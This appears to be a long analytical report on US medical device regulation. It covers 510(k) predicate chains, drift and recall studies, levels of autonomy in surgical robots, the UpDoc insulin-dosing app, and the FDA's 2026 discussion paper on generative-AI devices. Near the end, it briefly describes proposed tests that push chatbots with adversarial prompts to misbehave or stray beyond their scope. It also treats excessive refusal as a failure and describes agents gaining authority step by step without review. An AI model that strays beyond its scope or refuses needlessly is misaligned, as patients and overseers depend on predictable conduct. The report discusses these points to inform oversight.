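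Three of the 400 ancestors had been recalled because flaws in their design or materials seriously harmed patients. Twelve of the 74 recent meshes (16%) descended from at least one of them, and five descended from all three. The recalled meshes had been on the market for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other companies to cite them.

A mesh descended from a recalled one doesn't necessarily have the same flaw. Its maker may have cited the recalled mesh for its weave while using a different material, or may have fixed the fault. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that measuring how far devices inherit flaws is difficult. Their network shows which meshes to check, and they recommend that the FDA publish full family trees so that companies and researchers can check them quickly.

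### The da Vinci Si

Lefkovich and Rothenberg used the FDA's product codes as a faster way to detect drift, because comparing the technology of every device in a chain takes a long time and the necessary details are often missing. Each code covers devices with a similar use and technology, so a new code in a chain may indicate an important change.

They applied the method to the da Vinci Si, a system of surgeon-controlled robotic arms that the FDA cleared in 2009. Its network contained 50 different devices under 15 product codes, including equipment for freezing tissue, ultrasonic shears, a positioning device that the FDA groups with operating tables, and a surgical sponge. The sponge was included because an early version of the system came with its own set of basic surgical instruments.

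Five branches of simpler tools, each developed gradually, led to the da Vinci, a computer-controlled system that combined their functions in one machine. The FDA generally describes it as "endoscope and accessories", a category for instruments used to look inside the body, although surgeons use it to operate.

Most of the large jumps in the network came from multiple predicates, which the FDA allows, so rejecting split predicates would have done little to prevent them. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also point out that, under the rules, a company could obtain clearance for an intermediate device just to use it as a predicate for a more ambitious one, though they don't show that any company has done this.

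Their method can produce false alarms because a new code may reflect an administrative decision, and they could not tell whether the company or the FDA had chosen it. They also did not test whether the drift was harmful. They note that the da Vinci had been on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall, although they list 24 less serious ones for the Si model. In their view, a device can be safe after a great deal of drift if its predecessors were safe and someone tested the changes properly.

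### Recalled predicates and later recalls

The family trees show that drift occurs, but finding out whether it harms patients requires comparing many devices. Two studies published together in January 2023 made this comparison using recalls. A US device recall can mean repairing a product or correcting its label, as well as removing it from the market. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, with class I the most serious.

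Kadakia and colleagues, in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), examined 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) process and had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they identified, 56 (44%) had a predicate with its own class I recall. Among the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer devices. Devices with a predicate that had a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall as matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

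That is a large difference, but inherited flaws are only one possible explanation. Some types of device, such as infusion pumps, are more likely than others to fail dangerously, and devices of the same type tend to cite one another. Companies often cite their own earlier products, so poor quality control at one company could cause both recalls. A first recall may also make the company and the FDA examine similar devices more closely. Matching reduces these problems only where researchers can measure the relevant differences.

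A regulator's options also depend on when the predicate is recalled. In about a quarter of cases, the predicate was recalled before the new device was cleared, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. A ban on recalled predicates would have affected only those cases. In the rest, the recall came later, so the FDA would have had to go back to devices it had already cleared.

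Everhart and colleagues studied a much broader group in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023). They used software to extract the predicates from public documents for 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had a class I or class II recall. The researchers then estimated how the probability of a recall varied with the predicates a device cited.

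| Predicates cited | Change in the probability of a recall, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more with ongoing recalls, compared with none | +9.31 | 2.84 to 15.77 |
| One standard deviation more predicates | +1.25 | 0.62 to 1.87 |
| Newest predicate one standard deviation older | −0.78 | −1.29 to −0.30 |

The first result is an increase of about 81% over the average risk, but it applies to only 0.8% of the sample, the 280 or so devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused the whole increase, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices.

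The second result may partly reflect complexity, because a complicated device has more parts to compare and more that can go wrong. The third result, that devices with newer predicates had slightly more recalls, is more surprising if one assumes that old predicates are the main danger. One possible reason is that there has been less time for a recent predicate's faults to appear, as happened with the recalled meshes. Another is that companies cite recent predicates in fields where technology changes fast. Everhart and colleagues call their study exploratory and do not claim to have found a cause.

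Both studies examined the predicates a device cited directly, but neither measured the length of the chain or how far the device had drifted from the first device in it. They offer evidence that a predicate with problems is a warning sign, but they do not test whether many small changes add up to a more dangerous device.

### What a recall can reveal

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, and they can be particularly misleading in comparisons between routes to market, because far more devices come through a 510(k) than through a PMA. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that 71% of the 113 most serious device recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved 510(k) devices, but that share does not by itself show that a 510(k) device is more likely to be recalled.

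Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, compared the risk of recall per device for 28,556 devices. Devices with a PMA had 2.7 times the rate of recall over time and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recall of 510(k) devices. PMA devices, such as heart valves, are riskier to begin with, so these results don't show that clinical evidence makes devices more dangerous. Differences in underlying risk could also distort comparisons between 510(k) devices.

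Recall rates differ by type of device even within the 510(k) route. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 were recalled, compared with 11.4% of other 510(k) devices.

Many recalls have causes that a device could hardly inherit from its predicate, such as a contaminated batch. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) counted the causes recorded for 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Faulty materials or components and poor control of manufacturing each accounted for 11%. Device design accounted for 14% and software design for 7%, and design flaws might pass from one device to the next.

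Counting recalls can also understate harm. Zargar and Carr note that companies often stop selling a flawed mesh without the FDA recording a recall. Such a mesh would look safe in a study based on recalls.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Most AI-enabled devices come through a 510(k), so their recalls might show whether predicate chains suit software. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether devices without clinical evidence have more recalls.

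Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled. Those 60 accounted for 182 recall events, 43% of them within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, they found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

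The type of company mattered more. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But large companies may also sell more units and be better at finding faults, so some of their extra recalls may reflect diligence.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern at first. Among 903 devices, companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference became much smaller once they accounted for other device features. For a typical AI radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped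 almost completely.

Hardware explains some of the original difference. Companies had recalled 12.1% of AI devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. The sample included only 43 recalled devices, so Ren and colleagues could not separate the effects of hardware, clinical evidence and other factors very precisely.

Chen and colleagues found that software problems caused 46% of 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 9% of recalls of 510(k) devices in general. Most of these problems were faults in software design. Seven recalls were attributed to software changes or change control, and companies were still investigating another 37. These figures give little support to the idea that updates are the main reason AI devices are recalled, and they don't cover drift that never led to a recall.

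### Arguments for and against the 510(k)

In a 2011 report, the Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) route could not become a reliable check on safety and effectiveness as long as its legal test was substantial equivalence. It advised the FDA to replace the route with a system that evaluated devices before and after they went on sale. It objected to the logic of the test and did not find that the devices on the market were generally unsafe. Zargar and Carr also want to end the route, at least for implants that can cause irreversible harm, such as meshes.

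Defenders of the route reply that it exists to allow incremental change, and that a company that makes a catheter tip slightly softer should not have to prove again what people already know about catheters. Lefkovich and Rothenberg, who think some chains need more scrutiny, agree that a rule against all drift would stop useful improvements. A new class II device must also meet any special controls for its type, whatever its predicate was like.

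The record partly supports the claim that most chains are harmless. In Everhart and colleagues' sample, nearly 89% of devices had no class I or class II recall by the end of 2020. *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, a news report republished by the National Center for Health Research, includes the FDA's comparison of fewer than 150 serious recalls over five years with about 120,000 devices. These figures are reassuring for the average device, but a few bad implant models can injure many thousands of patients.

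A stricter review before sale would not catch everything either. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that had gone through a PMA and found that most characteristics of the devices, their trials and their reviews did not predict recalls. This favours the part of the Institute of Medicine's proposal on evaluating devices after sale.

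The strongest criticism of the 510(k) is that no reviewer has to consider the total change from the first device in a chain to the last, and this criticism does not depend on recall rates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg propose a compromise in which the FDA would let ordinary chains continue but use a map of predicates to find the points where a device differs sharply from what came before. It could ask for further evidence there, such as a small clinical trial. Such a map would work best for sudden jumps, so reviewers would also need a fixed baseline to catch slow drift.

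### The FDA's guidance on choosing a predicate

In 2018, the FDA proposed drawing attention to devices that relied on old predicates, possibly those more than ten years old, because it wanted companies to compare their products with more modern technology. After public comments, it decided that age was a poor guide. An older implant may have years of data on how patients fared, while a newer software device may have better security. Everhart and colleagues also found that devices with newer predicates had slightly more recalls, which counts against a simple age limit.

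The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft issued that September, focuses on the predicate's quality instead. It recommends choosing a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- has continued to perform as safely as expected;
- has no unresolved safety problems related to its design or use;
- has had no design-related recall.

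If no such predicate exists, the company should explain how its device deals with the known problems. The draft also asks companies to describe their choice of predicate in the public summary, which would make chains easier to study. It does not change the test for substantial equivalence, and its recommendations would be nonbinding even in a final version. The draft concerns only the immediate predicate, so a company could follow it at every step and still produce a device very different from the first in its chain.

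The FDA has not scheduled a final version of its draft predicate guidance. For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, the agency put the guidance on an "Under Construction List". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* separates guidance the agency intends to publish during the year from guidance it only intends to develop, and the predicate draft was not on either of the lists for publication. Everhart's team has suggested a more modest change, according to the University of Minnesota, which is to require companies to tell the FDA when a predicate they cite has an ongoing recall. The rules did not require this when the study came out.

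## Medical devices that gained independence within one risk class

Materials and designs changed along the predicate chains behind hip implants and surgical meshes, but surgeons still made the decisions. Other devices have taken over some decisions or actions. One surgical robot mills bone while the surgeon watches, and an app can tell a patient with diabetes to take more insulin. The FDA puts both in class II, its moderate-risk tier, along with much simpler robots and calculators.

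### Five levels of autonomy in surgical robots

The FDA cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, as a class II device in 1993 and followed that precedent for later surgical robots. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to emphasise that a surgeon directly and continuously controls them.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) questioned that description. They screened 37,981 records from device databases and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They then graded each robot on a five-level scale of how much it decides and does by itself.

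| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (robot assistance) | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) | 13 |
| 2 (task autonomy) | Carries out preprogrammed movements for a particular task | 4 (8%) | 3 |
| 3 (conditional autonomy) | Works out a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 (6%) | 3 |
| 4 and 5 (up to full autonomy) | Makes decisions independently | 0 | – |

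The da Vinci, a level 1 robot, does nothing unless the surgeon moves its controls. At level 3, the TSolution One designs a plan for a patient's knee or hip and then mills the bone by itself, while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool. A second robot at level 3 proposes where to take samples from a patient's prostate and positions the needle guide, and the third harvests hair follicles for transplants.

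Of the 49 robots, 44 came through a 510(k), including all three at level 3, and five through a De Novo request. Lee and colleagues did not search the FDA's PMA database, where a class III robot would normally appear, but they state that the FDA regulates all surgical robots as class II.

The shared class may be reasonable, because a more independent device is not necessarily more dangerous. A level 3 robot that removes hair follicles can probably do less harm than a level 1 robot operating near a major blood vessel. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure and that their scale does not account for this.

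The FDA also relies on the surgeon as a safeguard. With robots at levels 2 and 3, the surgeon must review the proposed actions and decide which to allow. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate for current robots but not for more independent ones. The safeguard also depends on how carefully surgeons review a plan after they have already seen a few hundred good ones, which the study did not examine.

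### When the more independent robots arrived

Among the seven surgical robots above level 1, the newest are not the most independent, as we would expect if surgical robots had moved up the scale step by step.

| Robot | Task | Level | First FDA clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | Prostate biopsy | 3 | 2011 |
| ARTAS iX | Hair follicle extraction | 3 | 2011 |
| CorPath GRX | Procedures in blood vessels | 2 | 2012 |
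| TSolution One | Knee and hip surgery | 3 | 2015 |
| Senhance | Keyhole surgery | 2 | 2017 |
| AquaBeam | Removal of prostate tissue | 2 | 2017 |
| TMINI | Knee surgery | 2 | 2023 |

All three level 3 robots were first cleared by 2015, and the four level 2 robots are mostly newer. Lee and colleagues describe a gradual shift towards automating tasks since 2017, but it consists of three robots.

Some growth in autonomy may not appear in the dates, which are those of each robot's first clearance. Of the 49 robots, 15 were first cleared before 2015 and cleared again later for expanded capabilities. A robot first cleared in 2011 may have done much less by itself then. Lee and colleagues graded each robot only once, so their study cannot show whether any robot moved up a level. To find out, researchers would have to grade each of a robot's clearances separately.

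The study therefore provides good evidence that class II devices vary widely in independence, but its evidence about how devices reach the upper end of that range is weak. All three level 3 robots had clinical test data, compared with 31% of those at level 1. Three robots are a very small sample, but the figures are consistent with a regulator asking for more evidence when a robot does more, while keeping it in the same class.

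### Machine learning that the FDA summaries left out

According to their FDA documents, two of the 49 robots used machine learning, for tasks such as controlling the camera and taking measurements. On their websites, the makers of three others, ARTAS iX, CORI and Artemis, advertised machine-learning functions that did not appear in the FDA summaries. The maker of ARTAS iX claimed that the robot's software learns new patterns "to deliver continuous improvement".

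Lee and colleagues did not investigate the mismatch, which could have several causes. Marketing departments use the term "machine learning" loosely. The FDA may have reviewed functions that are missing from the public summaries. A company may also have added a function after clearance and judged the change too small for a new 510(k). Only this last explanation would mean a robot had gained abilities without review.

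Even when a company submits a machine-learning function for review, the FDA has to decide what to compare it with. Lee and colleagues ask whether a robot without machine learning is a safe predicate for one that has it. They suggest that a scale like theirs could help the FDA set the requirements for substantial equivalence, so that robots with more independence come with clinical evidence.

Another option is to put any future level 4 or 5 robot in class III, where it would need premarket approval. Lee and colleagues expect this to make evaluation more rigorous but also more expensive, which could shut out small companies and specialties with small markets. Some experts also worry that such robots would in effect be practising medicine, which in the United States is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

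### UpDoc and the d-Nav System

Insulin-dosing software shows one link in a predicate chain in more detail. Many people with type 2 diabetes take insulin, and the right dose can change over weeks as their blood glucose rises or falls. Too little insulin leaves glucose too high, and too much can push it dangerously low.

On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Patients can type or speak to the UpDoc Agent to report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the doses they have taken. The clearance letter and company summary (FDA, 2025) describe this conversation but don't mention a language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), however, calls UpDoc a narrow language-model function that a clinician supervises. Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions.

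UpDoc's predicate is the d-Nav System, an earlier insulin-dosing app in which patients enter their data on a keypad. The FDA regulates both under the title "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which sounds like a device for estimating how well someone's lungs should work. The da Vinci's title, "endoscope and accessories", was similarly uninformative.

The odd title probably did little harm here. UpDoc's maker gave the app's common name as "drug dose calculator", and the FDA checked the software documentation against its requirements for a major level of concern because a wrong insulin dose can injure a patient.

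### Who controls the insulin dose

Although UpDoc can hold a conversation, it has much the same control over the dose as d-Nav. Readers can check this in the company's side-by-side comparison, which the FDA published.

| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the plan? | A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting dose and the treatment plan | A clinician chooses these and also sets the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting it |
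| Who calculates the next dose? | The software | The software, using the clinician's rules |
| Who applies it? | The patient | The patient |
| How much can one adjustment change the dose? | Up to 20%, or slightly under 30% for increases in some plans | As much as the clinician's plan allows, with a default limit of 20% |
| How often can the dose rise? | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |
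| How often can it fall? | Daily | Daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician |
| Who or what can stop it? | The patient can take a different dose and record it | The patient can do the same, the clinician can change the plan, and the software locks if the patient reports certain symptoms |

Neither app can inject insulin. The clinician sets the dose limits, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose within them, and the patient takes the insulin. UpDoc has some safeguards that its predicate lacks. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, UpDoc stops giving dose instructions and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

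This clearance may therefore be an example of regulatory review keeping a device's authority from growing. A company seeking 510(k) clearance had good reason to keep the new conversational component out of dosing decisions, because a language model that chose doses would have been much harder to compare with d-Nav. The documents do not show whether UpDoc's designers had this in mind or would have chosen a fixed algorithm anyway.

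UpDoc is looser than d-Nav in one respect. d-Nav's designers fixed the fastest pace of dose increases for everyone, whereas UpDoc leaves more of that decision to the clinician. Suppose a patient starts on 10 units a day and stays above the glucose target for four weeks. d-Nav could raise the dose by 20% each week, reaching about 21 units after four increases. UpDoc could raise it by 20% every three days, reaching about 52 units after nine. Both apps also have limits in units, which could stop the rise much earlier.

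A fixed algorithm also can't correct a wrong input. If the conversational component transcribed a spoken glucose reading of 81 as 181, the algorithm would calculate the dose for 181. Averaging several readings would reduce the effect of one such mistake.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes tests in which patients and clinicians used UpDoc without making errors that could have compromised safety. The company ran no clinical study and based its case for equivalence on tests of the software, its security and its usability.

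### Which parts of UpDoc can change

With the clearance, the FDA approved a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets the company make listed changes without another 510(k). Some of them are minor, such as translating the app into Spanish or Mandarin. Others affect how UpDoc doses insulin:

- raising or lowering the maximum dose that a clinician can configure;
- changing the default target range for glucose, or the number of readings in an average;
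- redefining the symptoms that the software recognises;
- adding doses that depend on meals, or sliding scales that link the dose to the latest reading.

The company's public summary describes the relevant category as revisions to default settings and clinical definitions. Only the FDA's decision summary mentions the maximum dose, and it gives no figure for how high the company may set that dose.

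A higher configurable maximum doesn't raise any patient's dose by itself, since a clinician still has to choose a maximum for that patient, but it would let through some typing errors that the old maximum blocked. Changes to the symptom definitions can affect when the software locks. Both are small changes to a safeguard, and the plan lets the company make them if they pass the plan's tests.

The plan also specifies what must not change, which many agents' owners don't do. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and the "core clinical decision-making" must stay the same. Letting a language model choose the dose would fall outside the plan. The company would then have to assess whether it needed a new 510(k), and it almost certainly would.

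UpDoc can now serve as a predicate for later devices. Suppose a later app proposed the whole treatment plan, and the clinician, who used to write the plan, only approved it. Its maker might describe the app as more insulin management for the same patients. Reviewers would have to recognise the change in the clinician's role as a new intended use or a new kind of risk, even though the insulin, the patients and the app's general purpose would all look familiar.

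### The FDA's two-axis grid

In August 2026 the FDA proposed a way to describe this kind of difference directly. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content, often in response to open-ended requests. The FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy, and the paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to adopt its ideas.

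The paper suggests placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts and has four positions. The examples below follow a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Information that doesn't direct an action | A score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke |
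| Information that directs an action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Prescribing a medicine while a clinician supervises |
| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing a medicine alone |

The other axis measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. An AI that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank lower than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both had the same supervision. The grid includes this potential harm, which Lee and colleagues' scale for surgical robots leaves out.

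Innolitics reports that the paper places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin near the high-risk end of its grid, even though such advice is only information. By that reasoning, d-Nav and UpDoc would rank about the same, because both tell patients what dose to take. d-Nav doesn't use generative AI, so the grid wouldn't formally apply to it, but the comparison supports the view that authority over dosing barely changed between the two apps.

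A device could also move across the grid without any change to its software. In Utah's acne pilot, for example, physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance after the first stage. If the FDA regulated such a system as a generative AI device, the system would move from supervised action towards fully autonomous action while doing the same task for the same kind of patient. Its position on the grid could show that change even though it would still be labeled class II.

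### Conversations that turn into instructions

The grid has four positions, but the FDA paper treats the difference between informing and directing as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal or closer to an action, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make it less directive.

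This matters most for chatbots. A patient might ask which foods raise blood sugar, then describe tonight's dinner, then ask whether to skip tonight's insulin. If the chatbot answers each message helpfully, the conversation moves from general information to a treatment decision in three turns, without a software update or a new permission. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess devices over whole realistic conversations, because testing single answers could miss the change.

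One of the paper's ten proposed benchmark elements tests whether a device stays within its intended scope. Testers would use long conversations, emotional pressure and prompts designed to make it misbehave. A device could also fail by refusing too much, since otherwise a company could pass the tests with a chatbot too cautious to be useful. Under the paper's proposal for emergency advice, sending every patient to hospital would likewise count as a harm, as would sending too few.

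Some tools that give health information may never face these tests. Since 2024, users of Dexcom's over-the-counter glucose sensors have been able to get personalised wellness advice from generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission. That may well be right for general wellness advice, but the FDA's approach would depend on what such a feature tells people, so a company could not settle the matter by calling its product informational.

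### Medical agents and later updates

The discussion paper includes separate questions about agents, which it describes as systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps or use outside tools, but it does not propose separate rules for them. Hall Render notes that the FDA may have no power to regulate some of their uses in health care, such as contacting patients, coordinating care and writing clinical notes. The agency could regulate an agent that controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action.

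An agent could become a medical device gradually. A hospital might start with one that reminds patients about appointments, then let it ask about symptoms, and later let it decide who needs to be seen first. Staff would see each addition as an ordinary improvement, but the last could make the agent a medical device, even though no reviewer had classified it.

For agents that do count as devices, the paper raises the question of how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standard they must meet. Its proposed benchmark would test whether an agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool has failed and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. These tests overlap with the parts of authority in the refunds example, especially prior approval and reversibility.

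The paper also suggests that makers test a device before sale and use the results as a fixed baseline. They would repeat the tests after later changes to the model, prompts, safeguards or other components, and compare the new results with the baseline. This would catch a slow decline in performance that a comparison with the previous version might miss.

A performance test doesn't fully measure an agent's authority, though. Suppose an agent drafts medication orders for a doctor to sign, and a hospital then lets it send them itself. Its score on clinical knowledge could be the same before and after the change. The paper proposes testing the final device as configured for real use, which would help if the maker controlled the permission, but a hospital's own settings would be harder to cover.

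Sometimes the change comes from a supplier. Many devices run on another company's general-purpose model, and that company may update it without involving the device maker. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is asking how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to these updates.

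The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch measures one fixed version of a device, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. This argument is persuasive for unexpected changes in performance but weaker for a device that is about to act with less supervision, because monitoring would find its mistakes only after patients had been exposed to them.

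In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device regulation specialist, doubts that the trade will happen. The FDA has already said in guidance on PMA and De Novo devices that data collected after sale may fill some gaps in the evidence on effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept such data.

### Objections to the grid

The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supported the two axes but objected to several ways the FDA might use them.

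One worry was that if a small difference in how the FDA describes a device leads to much heavier duties, companies may design their products to stay just inside the category with lighter duties instead of making them safer. Boeing's employees had a similar incentive when they decided how to describe MCAS. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. The FDA paper already leans that way, since it treats directiveness as a continuum. Crowell & Moring expect scrutiny of devices that take actions to be "calibrated rather than categorical".

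Gradual requirements would give companies less reason to keep their devices below a threshold, but a fixed baseline would still be needed. A company that made its device slightly more independent each year would have to provide only slightly more evidence each time.

The Chamber also preferred to use the grid to decide how much evidence and monitoring a device needs. It argued that a device's position on the grid should not determine its legal class, its route to market or whether it has a valid predicate. Existing law governs those decisions, and the Chamber warned against "a de facto new classification system". Covington had already pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

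The Chamber has a good legal case, since a discussion paper cannot change the statutory classes. The surgical robots also offer some support for keeping evidence requirements separate from risk class, because the most independent ones all had clinical data while remaining in class II. But this arrangement depends on reviewers asking for that evidence each time, whereas a higher class would make much of it compulsory.

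Even a grid used only for evidence needs clear criteria. The Chamber agreed that "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction harmless, but it complained that the paper explains only what doesn't make an output less directive, and never defines what makes one directive. It asked for worked examples from different fields of medicine, so that two companies with similar products would place them in similar positions on the grid. That would also make it easier to notice when a product had moved.

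The FDA is considering placing functions that patients use directly higher on the consequences axis, because patients often can't tell when an output is wrong. The Chamber replied that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the treatment. An app that collects information for a future appointment gives a doctor time to catch mistakes, but one that recommends an immediate medication change may not. By that standard, UpDoc would still rank fairly high, since patients can act on its instructions at once, though only within a plan that a clinician has set.

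The Chamber was also wary of the paper's plan to assess AI devices somewhat like doctors, with exams followed by supervised practice. It preferred tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency". One practical reason to agree is that a hospital might treat a high general score as permission to give a device tasks that nobody had tested.

Some of this disagreement predates the paper. In *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, Al-Faruque (2025) reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

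Formal policy could take years to develop. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that important guidance followed only some years later. In the meantime, the agency set much of its policy through individual decisions, and it approved the first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI devices before Congress had explicitly authorised them.

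## Changes to cleared devices that need no new review

A company can change a medical device many times after the FDA clears it. It may fix bugs, switch suppliers, adjust alarms or add features, and many of these changes need no new clearance. Changes made without a new clearance don't appear in a predicate chain, which contains only the versions that companies submitted to the FDA.

### How a company decides

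Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a company must submit a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The company itself judges whether a change meets either condition. If it decides that the change meets neither, it keeps a record of its reasons and makes the change.

According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the agency and manufacturers have sometimes disagreed about what "significant" and "major" mean. A company must file a 510(k) if its risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, even if the changed device then passes its tests. Significant effects include improvements, so a change intended to reduce a known danger will probably need a new 510(k).

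The FDA's quality rules still require companies to review, test and document changes that need no 510(k). FDA inspectors can ask to see the records, but by the time an inspector reads the company's reasoning and disagrees with it, patients may have used the changed device for years. Outside researchers can't study the records because they never see them.

### The steps for software

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) divides the decision into questions. "Significant harm" here means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional medical treatment.

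| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | Record it | Go to 2 |
| 2. Does it only return the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? | Record it | Go to 3a |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version doesn't already control? | New 510(k) | Go to 3b |
| 3b. Does it add or alter a safeguard needed to prevent significant harm? | New 510(k) | Go to 4 |
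| 4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? | New 510(k) | Record it, after checking for less obvious effects, such as those of rewriting much of the code |

Two of the FDA's examples concern a surgical robot that stops when the readings from its position sensors differ by too much. In one, the robot has been stopping needlessly, so the company lets the tip of the instrument move further before the robot stops. The company analyzes the new distance and finds it safe, but it still needs a new 510(k) because it has loosened a safeguard. In the other, the company improves the calculation and keeps the old distance, which doesn't count as altering the safeguard.

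Replacing a person's check with an automatic one can also require a 510(k). In another example, new software blocks results with invalid sample numbers, which laboratory staff used to look out for. The company has to file because a fault in the software could lose a patient's results or replace them with wrong ones. Removing professional supervision can have the same effect. Under the FDA's general guidance, a company that wants to sell a prescription device over the counter will probably need a new 510(k), but a company that makes an over-the-counter device prescription-only probably won't.

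These examples would be useful for AI agents because they treat the loss of a human check as a change to the product. They are less useful when a supplier makes the change. In one example, the maker of a patient monitor adjusts its software to accept a new version of another company's oxygen sensor. No 510(k) is needed because the sensor's specifications haven't changed. A new version of a language model rarely comes with such a clear assurance that it will behave like the old one.

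### Adding up changes since the last clearance

The FDA tells companies to compare each changed version with the version in their most recent 510(k), not with the previous release. If several changes together cross the threshold, the company should file a new 510(k), even if no single change would have required one. This fixed baseline closes the gap that let the refunds agent's authority grow by 25% a month.

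Suppose the FDA clears a blood test that takes ten minutes to react, and the company shortens the reaction by 12 seconds in each software release. After ten releases, the test takes eight minutes. Each reduction looks trivial on its own, but the company has to consider whether the full two-minute reduction could make the results less accurate. If so, it should file a new 510(k) that covers the whole reduction. The new 510(k) should also describe any other changes since the last clearance that are of a kind the original 510(k) would have mentioned.

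Once the FDA clears the eight-minute version, the count starts again from eight minutes. The company could later reach six minutes in the same way and cite its eight-minute test as the predicate. Each reviewer would have assessed a two-minute reduction, and neither would have had to consider the full four minutes. Adding up changes therefore limits drift within one clearance but not across a chain of clearances.

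Even within one clearance, the limit on changes made without a new review depends on the company. The guidance is not binding, the threshold is rarely a number, and the company adds up its own changes. Adding them up is manageable for reaction times but harder for ten unrelated changes to alarms, menus and default settings.

### PMA supplements for high-risk devices

A company that wants to change a high-risk device files a supplement to its original premarket approval (PMA). The Code of Federal Regulations exempts changes that don't affect safety or effectiveness from this requirement, and the company only has to report them periodically. A supplement needs to contain only the information that supports the change, so the company doesn't have to prove again that the whole device is safe.

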